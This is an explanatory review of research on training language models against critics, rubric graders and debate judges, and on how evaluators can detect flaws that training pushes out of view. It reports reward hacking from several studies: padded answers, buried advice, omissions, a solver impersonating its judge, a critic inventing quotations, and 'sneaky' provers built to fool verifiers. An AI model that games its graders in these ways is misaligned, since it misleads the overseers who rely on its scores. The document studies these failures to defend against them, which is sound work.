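- 0.5 if it is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details
- 0 if it has a fatal error or a severe omission

Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and training rewarded the verifier for matching their scores. But the verifier could give a bad proof the right score and still invent the flaws it listed. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score. Adding the meta-verifier's rating to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also supplied these quality ratings, so the real improvement may be smaller.

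The prover, the model that writes the proofs, then trained against the verifier. Early on, it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. Shao and colleagues made it follow each proof with a self-assessment in the verifier's format, and set the reward as

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment)

The prover receives no reward for a proof with a fatal error if it calls the proof complete, and up to 0.24 if it reports the error. For a proof that omits some details, the maximum reward is 0.50 if the prover claims the proof is complete and 0.62 if it admits the omission. The proof's own score doesn't depend on what the prover says about it. Admitting a fatal error therefore raises the prover's average reward whenever the verifier is more likely than not to find the error.

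As the prover improved, it wrote proofs whose flaws the verifier often missed in a single reading. The researchers had the verifier read each of these proofs many times and used the meta-verifier to confirm the issues it reported. If enough confirmed reports agreed on the lowest score, the proof received that score. If the meta-verifier confirmed no issues in any reading, the proof received a 1. The verifier then trained on these labels, which replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds.

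Human experts graded the final model's contest proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. For each problem, the model started from 64 candidate proofs and refined them for up to 16 rounds. DeepSeek also compared the model with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but its own verifier graded those proofs, so the results would not reveal any blind spots the verifier had passed on to the prover.

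The contest results have no control, such as the same model trained without the verifier. Still, a nearly perfect set of proofs leaves little room for hidden flaws, however the model was trained.

Proofs suit this method unusually well. If a proof skips a step, a critic can point to the two lines between which the argument breaks. The statement to prove also determines what the proof has to establish, whereas nothing in the request for the battery memo indicates that it should mention a permit. A critic can see a bad strategy because it never reaches the conclusion, and emphasis hardly matters because it doesn't affect whether a proof is valid. However, the grading scale doesn't penalize needless length, so proofs could become bloated.

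### Solutions that people can check

A model's solutions can become much harder to read when training ignores readability. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for right answers to school maths problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible while still ending in the right answer. As this training went on, contractors who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct became slower and less accurate.

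The remedy was a game between the prover and a much smaller verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from the original model and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover learned two roles. As a helpful prover, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. As a sneaky prover, it earned reward for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier.

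The next verifier also trained on the sneaky solutions, so it learned to catch mistakes that had fooled the last one. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find mistakes the verifier would miss.

The helpful solutions also became easier for people to check, although people played no part in the training. By the end, contractors judged them about as accurately as they had judged the original model's solutions. The model's own accuracy was substantially higher than at the start, but lower than that of the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. They suggest that having one model solve the problem freely and a second rewrite the solution for readers might avoid the loss, but they did not test this.

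The game worked when the verifier had used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to read. The researchers suspect that a prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size.

This is good evidence that a critic can protect a quality it doesn't score. The verifier predicted only correctness, the human judges were independent of it, and a model trained without the verifier provided a comparison. But the game needs problems with known answers, and memos and medical consultations rarely have them. When the prover was rewarded only for convincing the verifier, contractors' accuracy did not significantly change over the rounds. That result came from a pilot study with design flaws, so it is weak evidence either way.

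### Learning from a weaker critic

A critic can also give advice without setting a score. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answers a question, a weaker model criticises the answer, and the strong model tries again. The researchers keep a critique only if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct. They then train the strong model to imitate, without seeing the critique, the token probabilities it produces when it can see the critique.

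The filter matters because bad critiques make a model's answers worse. Before any training, one strong model solved 75 percent of graduate-level science questions in a test set at least once in four attempts. That share rose to 80 percent with the most helpful critiques and fell to 68 percent with the most misleading ones.

Training raised another model's average accuracy on 121 held-out science questions from 38.2 to 42.7 percent at the best checkpoint, but accuracy had fallen to 39.3 percent by the last one. In a separate experiment, a score for following instructions rose from 61.6 to 68.7 percent at the best checkpoint and was about as high at the last.

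In principle, this design should cause less displacement, because the critic never lowers a score, so the model is not rewarded for avoiding criticism. But Jin and colleagues measured only correct answers and compliance with instructions, so their results cannot show whether explanations became less complete or more slanted. Their filter also depends on checking whether a revised answer is correct, which limits the method on tasks too hard for anyone to judge.

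### A critic that keeps learning

The remaining designs aim to stop policies from exploiting a reward's weaknesses. A frozen critic has the same blind spots throughout training, so a policy can keep earning reward by exploiting them. *RLAC* (2025) trains the critic alongside the policy. When the policy writes a biography, the critic names one claim that is probably false, and the fact-checker FActScore tests it. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0; otherwise the policy earns the 1. With a perfect critic, checking one claim would be enough, because the critic would always name a false claim if the text contained one.

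The table gives the results for a model with 4 billion parameters that wrote eight-sentence biographies.

| Training | True claims | False or unsupported claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic trained alongside the policy | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Every claim checked (the method of Tian and colleagues) | 20.7 | 6.0 | 77.5% |

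The model trained against the frozen critic had higher precision, but it dropped about two true claims per biography, while the model trained against the learning critic added two. A developer who looked only at precision would choose the frozen critic and miss this loss. The frozen critic also became easy to satisfy. About 81 percent of the claims it flagged were true, compared with about 60 percent for the learning critic by round 16.

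The full fact-check is a fairer baseline than the frozen critic. Across two model sizes and two biography lengths, the full fact-check kept slightly more true claims than *RLAC* in three of four comparisons but left more false ones in all four. The learning critic's main advantage is that it needs fewer checks, about 77,000 in the largest comparison versus 439,000 for the full fact-check.

For biographies, this design makes the same check harder to game but no broader. The critic can only challenge claims in the biography, so it cannot flag omissions. FActScore also determined both the training reward and the test results. Counting true claims as well as measuring precision revealed the frozen critic's losses, but neither measure would reveal that a biography was full of trivial facts. The prompts fixed the number of sentences, which probably limited both padding and shortening.

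In programming, the design widens the checks because the critic can propose any test. The share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3 to 33.9 percent over three rounds, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39 percent. The researchers report that the policy got past the frozen critic by simplifying or shortening its programs instead of fixing their bugs. On a benchmark not used in training, the policy with the learning critic solved 93.3 percent of problems, against 92.1 percent with the frozen one. This difference is small, and a benchmark made of tests cannot detect a badly designed program.

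### Giving credit only for content that is there

Verifiers often give credit for content an answer lacks, as they did in Scale AI's checklist runs. To measure this in *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit in training, had GPT-5.5 delete everything the relevant criterion required, and graded the shortened answers. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 percent of the cases where it had credited the intact answer, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8 percent. In one example, a criterion required the answer to ask where a patient lived, and a judge credited an answer that only noted that guidelines differ between regions.

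Their method replaces the usual yes or no with three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports that content. Only the lowest of the three counts. After adding up the criteria, the method multiplies the total by

(1 + Q) / 2

where Q is the lowest of three further scores, for relevance, coherence and concision. Suppose a padded answer earns 0.8 on the criteria and has a Q of 0.2, while a focused answer earns 0.6 and has a Q of 0.9. The padded answer ends with 0.48 and the focused one with 0.57. Under an ordinary sum of points, the padded answer would have won.

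For open-ended questions, another check uses a small reader model, which answers multiple-choice questions about the facts of a case using only the policy's answer. The policy's reward rises with the number the reader gets right. The researchers keep only the multiple-choice questions that the reader gets wrong without the policy's answer. This check resembles the list method for finding missing facts in medical notes. Each prompt also has a twin with one changed fact, such as the patient's age, which makes it harder to earn reward with a generic answer.

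The rubric also changes during training. The kinds of criteria that the policy often fails are given more weight, and a language model rewrites unclear criteria. Fan and Yoon accept a rewrite only if it brings the verdicts closer to those of a reference panel and leaves the original requirement unchanged. In one run, the rewrites changed 45 percent of the HealthBench criteria. Rewrites can stop a vague mention from earning credit, but they cannot add requirements missing from the original rubric. The wider coverage comes from Q and the reader model.

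The experiments do not show whether that wider coverage works. On the hardest HealthBench questions, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 10.6 for accuracy after ordinary GRPO training and 13.0 after MetaRubric. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, reached 13.3 without MetaRubric. When the researchers froze the rubric's wording and weights but kept the rest of the method, the score fell to about 9.9, below the score for ordinary GRPO. The extra checks therefore did not produce the gain on their own, and no experiment tested Q separately.

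GPT-5.5 graded these answers only on the accuracy part of the benchmark, so its scores provide little evidence about padding or buried advice. A second benchmark, PubMedQA, needs no judge because its questions have a yes, no or maybe answer. The model being trained scored 72.4 percent on it after ordinary GRPO, 76.6 after Dr. GRPO and 78.4 after MetaRubric. Correctness improved, though each method had only one training run, and correctness is the kind of quality that critics already handle best.

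### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* uses a much simpler method, which removes a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria from the reward at each training step. It scores all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A habit that satisfies one generic criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, is then rewarded only some of the time.

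The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters and tracked it with two judges. GPT-4o-mini set the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the held-out judge. The test prompts came from other datasets, with criteria that had not appeared in training. These are the held-out judge's scores:

| Subject | Criteria dropped | Highest score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
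| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. A developer who can use a held-out judge would do better to stop training at the peak, since the model trained without dropout scored ten points higher at its peak than the dropout model averaged later. Dropout is most useful when developers can't tell where the peak is.

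Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which weakens the effect of dropout. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50 percent chance of removal, all three disappear only one time in eight. Block dropout groups similar criteria and removes them together, so the requirement disappears half the time. In the reported comparisons, it scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

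The medical gains may be mostly chance. The researchers ran only one medical setting twice, training a 4-billion-parameter model with half the criteria dropped. One run averaged 26.2 and the other 23.1, while the model trained without dropout averaged 23.2. The three-point gain disappeared in the second run, and the 8-billion-parameter model's medical gain was only two points. The seven-point gain in science is more likely to be real.

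Dropout doesn't extend what the rubric covers, and dropping 60 percent of the medical criteria brought the score slightly below the score without dropout. The held-out judge was less lenient than the training judge and used different criteria, so it could catch undeserved credit. But it also graded against checklists, and a judge that only checks off criteria would not generally mark an answer down for its length. In science, every late answer from the model trained without dropout ran to the maximum length.

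### Attacking the rubric before training

Missing criteria have to be found before they can be added. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds them with an attacker, a language model that tries to write a bad answer that still meets every criterion. Asked for the capital of France, the attacker might name Paris but place it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the city's name would give this answer full marks.

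The attack succeeds if the verifier gives the answer full marks and a separate judge confirms that it has a serious defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer agrees that the valid criteria are intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds per prompt and stops early after repeated rounds without an accepted revision.

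This design widens what the rubric checks, because any defect the judge recognises, including an important omission, can lead to a new or stricter criterion. On one set of questions, the average number of criteria per rubric rose only from 4.4 to 4.7.

Yang and colleagues first tested how often a rubric gave the better of two existing answers the higher score. Repair raised this rate from 70.1 to 77.1 percent, and the best competing method reached 74.0 percent. When the attacker only described possible defects, without writing an answer that had them, the rate was 71.7 percent. Asking a model to criticise its own rubric therefore helped little, perhaps because nobody could verify the defects it described.

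A rubric that ranks existing answers well can still fail in training, so the researchers also trained three small policies on 2,000 prompts. The repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. Several of these measures compare whole answers without using the training rubric, so they could in principle reveal a flaw that the rubric missed. On one of them, which adjusts for answer length, a 7-billion-parameter policy won 28.9 percent of comparisons before training, 30.2 percent after training with unrepaired rubrics and 33.6 percent after training with repaired ones.

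GPT-4.1 judged these comparisons and may share some preferences with the verifier, GPT-4.1-mini, which comes from the same family. Yang and colleagues did not compare the reward with a held-out score during training, so they claim only indirect evidence that repair reduces reward hacking. The rubric also stays fixed once training starts, so the policy may still find a defect the attacker missed.

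Other methods refine criteria by comparing responses. Yang and colleagues count *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) among the methods that improve rubrics from available responses. They object that these responses may not exploit the rubric's gaps, and if they don't, comparing them won't reveal those gaps.

### Ranking the designs by strength of evidence

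The order below reflects how well each experiment shows that flaws did not move to unchecked places. A large rise in the main score counts for little if nobody looked for flaws elsewhere.

1. **DeepSeekMath-V2.** Human experts marked whole proofs, and omissions cost marks. The evidence covers only proofs, where omissions are unusually easy to find.
2. **Prover-verifier games.** People tested a quality that the reward did not measure, and a comparison model shows the loss that training would otherwise have caused. The tasks were school maths problems with known answers.
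3. ***RLAC*.** The frozen critic isolates the effect of letting the critic learn, and the count of true claims exposes one kind of omission. For biographies, however, the same fact-checker ran the training and the test.
4. ***Rubric Armor*.** Whole-answer comparisons favoured it across three policies, but no experiment counted omissions or other unflagged flaws.
5. ***Rubric Dropout*.** It has the best record of how quality changed during training. That record shows a slower decline, and one of the medical gains vanished when the researchers repeated the run.
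6. ***MetaRubric*.** It checks for more kinds of flaw than any other design here. Its tests mostly measured accuracy, and a different training algorithm achieved much of the same gain.
7. **Weak-critic distillation.** The experiments measured nothing beyond correct answers and compliance with instructions.

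## How can an evaluator find flaws that have moved?

Several training methods ranked low above because nobody had looked for flaws that the critic could not point to. An evaluator can look for them by having judges compare whole answers without the rubric, by scoring answers on expert criteria that training never used, by planting omissions, or by comparing each answer with one that somebody wrote independently. The evaluator can run these checks during or after training, as long as the results are not used in the reward.

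### Comparing whole answers without the rubric

An evaluator can give a judge a request and two anonymous answers, one from before training and one from after, and ask which is better. This comparison can expose padding, buried advice and a poor approach, but it can expose a missing fact only if the judge has the source or happens to know the fact.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* showed each judge every pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted a preference only if it was the same both times. In 300 medical comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model 136 times and the model trained on a sum of points 71 times. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model 229 times and the trained one 16 times. But the two judges disagreed about the model trained with ProRubric. Of the comparisons in which its preference counted, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 33 percent,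 and GPT-5.6-luna in 80 percent. A developer who used only one of these judges would have had a fairly clear answer and no reason to doubt it.

The method takes little work. Two judges who read 300 pairs in both orders make 1,200 judgments. Following a whole training run takes more, because the evaluator has to repeat the process at each checkpoint.

Adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 20 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 10 percent of the time. If all three make the same errors, the majority is still wrong 20 percent of the time. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Scale AI researchers chose a panel of judges from three companies, but they did not rule out errors that the panel shares with the training verifiers. This is a real concern because their weak and strong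 verifiers failed in nearly the same ways.

Model judges also tend to prefer long answers. That preference can't explain the medical result, since the untrained model's answers were much shorter. But the researchers told the judges to consider unnecessary verbosity, and judges without that instruction might have chosen differently. The researchers also had both trained models answer again with a limit of 2,048 tokens. ProRubric beat the ordinary sum in 83 percent of the decided medical comparisons and 79 percent of the scientific ones. The limit keeps either model from winning just by writing a very long answer, though the answers can still differ in length.

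### Expert criteria that training never used

Experts can write down what a good answer must do, and developers can keep those criteria out of training. The clearest example so far is the appropriateness score, which fell by more than half when a model was trained on medical checklists. The score uses 34 criteria that physicians agreed on for HealthBench. Evaluators can use such criteria to detect any fault the experts thought of, including advice that is present but hard to find. In one answer from the trained model, the instruction to call emergency services did not appear until after 2,165 characters.

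How well the criteria expose flaws depends on the judge that applies them. Before the model was trained, a judge from the same family as the training verifier passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on about a quarter of the physician criteria. After training, this happened on nearly half. So an evaluator who reuses the training judge with new criteria will probably underestimate the damage.

Checking a judge against people is expensive. HealthBench's test set for judges has 60,896 physician labels. Comparing DeepSeek-V4-Pro's judgments with those labels showed that it was weak at judging how complex a response should be. Its agreement with physicians on this was 0.45, compared with 0.57 between physicians.

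Published criteria can also become targets. HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor, has 525 tasks drawn from clinicians' conversations with chatbots. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes a system of cooperating AI agents that was refined over many versions while being measured on this benchmark. The system scored 62.7, compared with 43.7 for answers written by physicians. It may give better answers than the physicians did, or it may have become fitted to the rubrics, and the score alone cannot show which. The score also rose to 65.9 when Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers instead of GPT-5.4.

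### How HealthBench Professional adjusts for length

Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion. To correct for this, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and estimated how much the score rises with length. *KMed-31B Technical Report*, which describes another medical model, gives the resulting formula for each answer:

adjusted score = s − c·(ℓ − 2000)

Here *s* is the ordinary score between 0 and 1, ℓ is the length in characters, and *c* is 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) then averages the adjusted scores and multiplies by 100. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, and each additional 500 characters lowers it by 1.47 points.

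OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) applies the same method to the original HealthBench, where the penalty is 2.99 points per 500 characters. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.1 led GPT-5 by 64.2 to 63.1, but its answers averaged 4,222 characters, compared with 2,904 for GPT-5. After the adjustment, GPT-5 leads by 57.7 to 50.9.

The penalty on the physicians' shared criteria is only 0.20 points per 500 characters. This may be because those criteria are harder to satisfy by writing more, but the models also score about 95 on them, which leaves little room for length to make a difference.

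The adjustment has three weaknesses:

- **It can't tell padding from substance.** *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimated a similar correction by asking two models for concise, default and detailed answers. The researchers note that such instructions change the content as well as the length, so they treat the adjusted scores only as a check on their results.
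- **It may not hold for very long answers.** The model trained with ProRubric wrote about 9,800 characters per answer. At HealthBench's rate it would lose 47 points, more than its whole coverage score of 35. A straight line fitted to ordinary answers probably shouldn't stretch that far.
- **It pays for leaving things out.** Answers under 2,000 characters gain points. If a warning takes 500 characters and earns less than 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional, deleting it raises the adjusted score.

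The last weakness matters most if developers include the adjusted score in a reward. They would then be rewarding brevity, and a model could raise its reward by omitting things.

### Planting omissions

If the evaluator removes an important fact from a good output, there is no doubt about what is missing. Fox and colleagues did this with medical notes, and their best single judge caught 36.9 percent of the faulty notes while wrongly flagging 6.2 percent of the good ones. An evaluator can use such rates to estimate how many omissions a model really makes:

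true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose this judge flags 10 percent of a model's notes before training and 15 percent afterwards. By the formula, the share of notes with an omission rises from 0.038/0.307, or 12 percent, to 0.088/0.307, or 29 percent. That share more than doubles, although the share of notes flagged rises by only five percentage points.

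The correction is useless with a poor judge, such as the one that flagged 8.3 percent of faulty notes and 6.5 percent of good ones. The correction divides by the difference between those rates, 0.018, so one extra percentage point of flags changes the estimate by 56 percentage points.

Most of the expense is preparing correct notes to delete facts from. The bigger problem is that the deletions may not resemble the omissions a model learns to make. Training against a critic favours omissions that the critic misses, so a judge that tends to miss the same things will probably catch fewer learned omissions than planted ones. Evaluators can reduce this problem by planting omissions in the trained model's own outputs, and by sometimes burying a fact or making it vague instead of deleting it.

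### An answer that somebody else wrote

A list of required facts contains only what its author thought of. An expert who answers the question from scratch may bring up something that isn't on the list, or take a different approach.

OpenAI used this design for *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Physicians answered representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared their answers with those of several models, reviewing 3,500 responses. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians for accuracy, communication, completeness, following instructions and help with health decisions. It also found that the model missed warning signs or needed referrals less often than the physicians did.

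This result is good news about the answers, although OpenAI was testing its own product. It doesn't show what effect the critics had on the model, because the comparison didn't include a copy trained without them.

The design needs experts both to write answers and to judge. Their answers are also imperfect references. *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, had four to six experts answer each question without seeing each other's work. Their answers averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500. A short expert answer leaves out a lot, so a longer answer can look more complete without being more useful. Having several experts helps, because a fact that four out of five mention is probably important.

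### Would an interested party reveal the missing fact?

All four designs leave the evaluator to find what is missing. Economists have studied whether someone who has the information would reveal it voluntarily. In separate papers from 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered a seller who can prove facts about a product or stay silent, but cannot lie. They found that the seller reveals everything if the buyer treats silence as bad news.

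Suppose the writer of the battery memo wants the manager to sign. The writer has a letter showing how many years are left on the factory's permit, which is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The writer can include the letter or leave it out.

1. If the manager assumes that a missing letter means an average permit of 2 years, writers with 3 or 4 years will include it.
2. A missing letter now suggests 0, 1 or 2 years, an average of 1. A writer with 2 years therefore includes it too.
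3. The average for a missing letter falls to 0.5, so a writer with 1 year also includes it.

Only a writer whose permit has run out stays silent, and the manager can infer this from the silence.

The argument fails if the writer has an excuse for not showing the letter. Suppose half of all writers never received it, and the manager can't tell which. Writers with 0 or 1 year left can then stay silent and be mistaken for writers who never received the letter. When a writer shows no letter, the manager's best estimate is about 1.6 years, so writers with 0 or 1 year left wouldn't gain by showing theirs. Language models have a similar excuse, because a model may have missed the letter in the folder.

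The manager also has to know that permits matter, because nobody can treat every omission as bad news. A judge model that did so would mark down every memo.

Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that competition can replace this suspicion and expertise. Suppose a naive manager adds up whatever facts are presented and signs if the total is positive. The supplier's advocate mentions lower prices (+6) and reliable deliveries (+2). A rival produces the permit letter (−12), so the manager learns about the permit without having to ask, and the total falls to −4. If the advocate can then prove that the supplier can renew the permit for a fee (+7), the total rises to +3 and the manager signs.

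For this to work, people must be able to verify the facts, and whenever the decision is wrong, someone who knows the missing fact must want it known. Rivalry between advocates does not by itself guarantee the second condition. If two advocates each want the company to rely on a single supplier, but disagree about which one, neither gains by pointing out that relying on one supplier is dangerous.

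### Debate between models

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed creating such a rivalry in training. Two AI agents take turns making short statements, and a person judges which of them gave the most true, useful information. One agent wins only if the other loses, so an opponent could win by mentioning the permit, even if the judge had never thought of it.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the few pixels that two debaters chose to reveal. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Neither could lie about a pixel, but each could choose pixels that helped its case. The judge was right 59.4 percent of the time with six random pixels and 88.9 percent with six pixels from a debate. Selective use of true evidence did not mislead this judge much when an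 opponent could also choose what to reveal.

Debates about memos are harder. The opponent needs access to the folder and has to notice the letter. If both debaters are copies of the same model, they may overlook the same things. The judge must also be able to check that the letter exists, or an opponent could win by inventing one.

### When nobody can find the wrong step

An opponent may know that an argument is wrong without being able to show where. Barnes and Christiano described this *obfuscated-arguments problem* in *Debate update* (2020), after running debates between people.

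An argument can have 100 plausible steps, one of which is false, without either debater knowing which one. An opponent who challenges a step at random finds the error one time in a hundred, so a critic that has to quote the faulty line will usually miss it. The opponent could tell the judge that there must be an error somewhere, but the same could be said against a long argument that is sound. Accepting such arguments could therefore let dishonest debaters win with them, while rejecting them would make honest debaters lose with sound ones.

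Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the opponent's job. The debate now runs as follows:

1. A *prover* makes a claim and breaks it into subclaims.
2. An *estimator* gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and argues that its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a person can check.

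The estimator can account for the false step without finding it, by giving each of the 100 steps a 99 percent chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, so the argument hasn't established its conclusion. The prover can't identify the false step either, and 99 percent is correct on average, so the prover gains nothing by challenging the estimate for a random step.

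Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, provided the arguments are *stable*. Roughly, an argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims don't greatly change the probability of its main claim. The 100-step chain is not stable, because raising the estimate for each step from 99 to 99.9 percent raises the probability of the conclusion from 37 to 90 percent. The same change would barely affect a conclusion that rested on the average of 100 separate pieces of evidence.

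This assumption is demanding because many correct arguments are long chains in which every step matters. In those cases, the prover would need to find a sturdier argument for the same conclusion, and one may not exist. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou were the first to train language models with this protocol, using questions with checkable answers about long texts. They report that the protocol failed because of misaligned incentives, even though they had designed the rewards to fit the theory's assumptions.

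### What happened when models trained by debate

Simpler forms of debate have done better. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained a model to debate questions about stories the judge could not read. This raised the judge's accuracy by about 4 percentage points, while training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such gain. This experiment comes closest to testing omissions, because the judge depended on the debaters for every fact.

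Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate at Google DeepMind on hard maths problems. One copy of a model tried to solve the problem, and another copy, the critic, argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, which did not change during training, voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes it won, and the critic received the rest. The researchers used the correct answers to measure the results, but not to calculate the debate reward.

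| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems | What happened to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Got steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Stayed reliable for much longer |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% | No judge |

The gain of two points is modest. The more important result is that accuracy stayed close to its peak with a critic but declined without one, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training. Without a critic, the solver learned to impersonate the judge or a critic in its own solutions, and did so in about 90 percent of cases by the time training was 30 percent complete.

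The critic found ways to cheat too. Before the researchers limited its length, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, because the judge preferred long text. They then limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, depending on the run. With a weakened judge, the critic often made up quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict it. But a tight word limit can prevent it from explaining a subtle error or why an omission matters.

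In this experiment the judge saw the whole problem and only had to decide whether the final answer was right, so the results provide little evidence about omissions or framing.

A critic also can't help a judge that learns nothing from it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of strong debaters and weaker judges on code and logic puzzles, without training them. In three pairs, adding a critic cut the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one good critique may be enough when nobody is training a model against the judge.

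People may make better judges than weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), models argued for assigned sides over three rounds and were not allowed to concede. People corrected their judgments through these debates, but weaker models did not.

### A plan for the battery memo

None of these experiments counted both the flaws that a critic can flag and those it can't. An evaluator could do so for purchasing memos like this:

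1. **Prepare the reference.** Collect 200 folders of documents that training will not use. Before anyone sees a memo, purchasing experts list the facts in each folder that could change the decision, grade their importance and write their own recommendation.
2. **Train a control.** Start with one model and train copies of it in two ways. Both kinds of training reward memos that a judge prefers, but only one also penalises false statements that a critic flags. Everything else stays the same, including the number of steps. Do three runs of each.
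3. **Collect the memos.** The original model and the six trained copies each write a memo for every folder. Remove anything that identifies the model and shuffle the memos.
4. **Count both kinds of flaw.** Graders who played no part in the reward count false statements against the folder and missing facts against the experts' list. They record buried facts separately, and note whether the memo considers the option that the experts recommended.
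5. **Test the graders.** Delete listed facts from some of each model's memos and measure how often the graders notice.

The last step can reverse the result. Suppose the graders find 0.90 serious omissions per memo from the original model and 0.84 from the model trained against the critic. If they notice 60 percent of the planted omissions in the original model's memos but only 40 percent in the trained model's, perhaps because its memos are longer, the corrected estimates are about 1.5 and 2.1, so the trained model leaves out more.

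The table shows invented results, averaged per memo, after this correction. The last three rows show alternative outcomes for the model trained against the critic.

| Model | False statements | Serious omissions | Omissions as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Control | 3.6 | 1.4 | 28% |
| Critic: composition effect only | 1.0 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Critic: displacement | 1.0 | 2.1 | 68% |
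| Critic: the whole memo improves | 1.0 | 0.7 | 41% |

Omissions make up a larger share of the flaws in all three outcomes, even when their number halves. The evaluator should therefore compare both the number of omissions and the importance of the missing facts with those in the control.

Repeated runs matter more here than extra memos. Suppose runs of the same training vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 omissions per memo. With one run of each kind, the difference between them has a standard error of at least 0.42, so a gap of 0.7 could easily be due to chance. Using three runs of each lowers this minimum to 0.24, while adding more folders would not change it.

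Grading each of the plan's 1,400 memos once, at 20 minutes per memo, would take about 470 hours. Experts could grade the memos for 50 of the folders in under 120 hours. Judge models from outside the model families used in training could grade the rest, once the evaluator has checked their grades against the experts' grades.

Even clear displacement would not show that the critic made the memos worse overall. In the displacement row, the memos had 2.6 fewer false statements each than the control memos, but 0.7 more serious omissions. To find out which change matters more, the evaluator can give the memos to managers who have not seen the folders, allow them a few minutes each, and count how often they make the decision the experts recommended.
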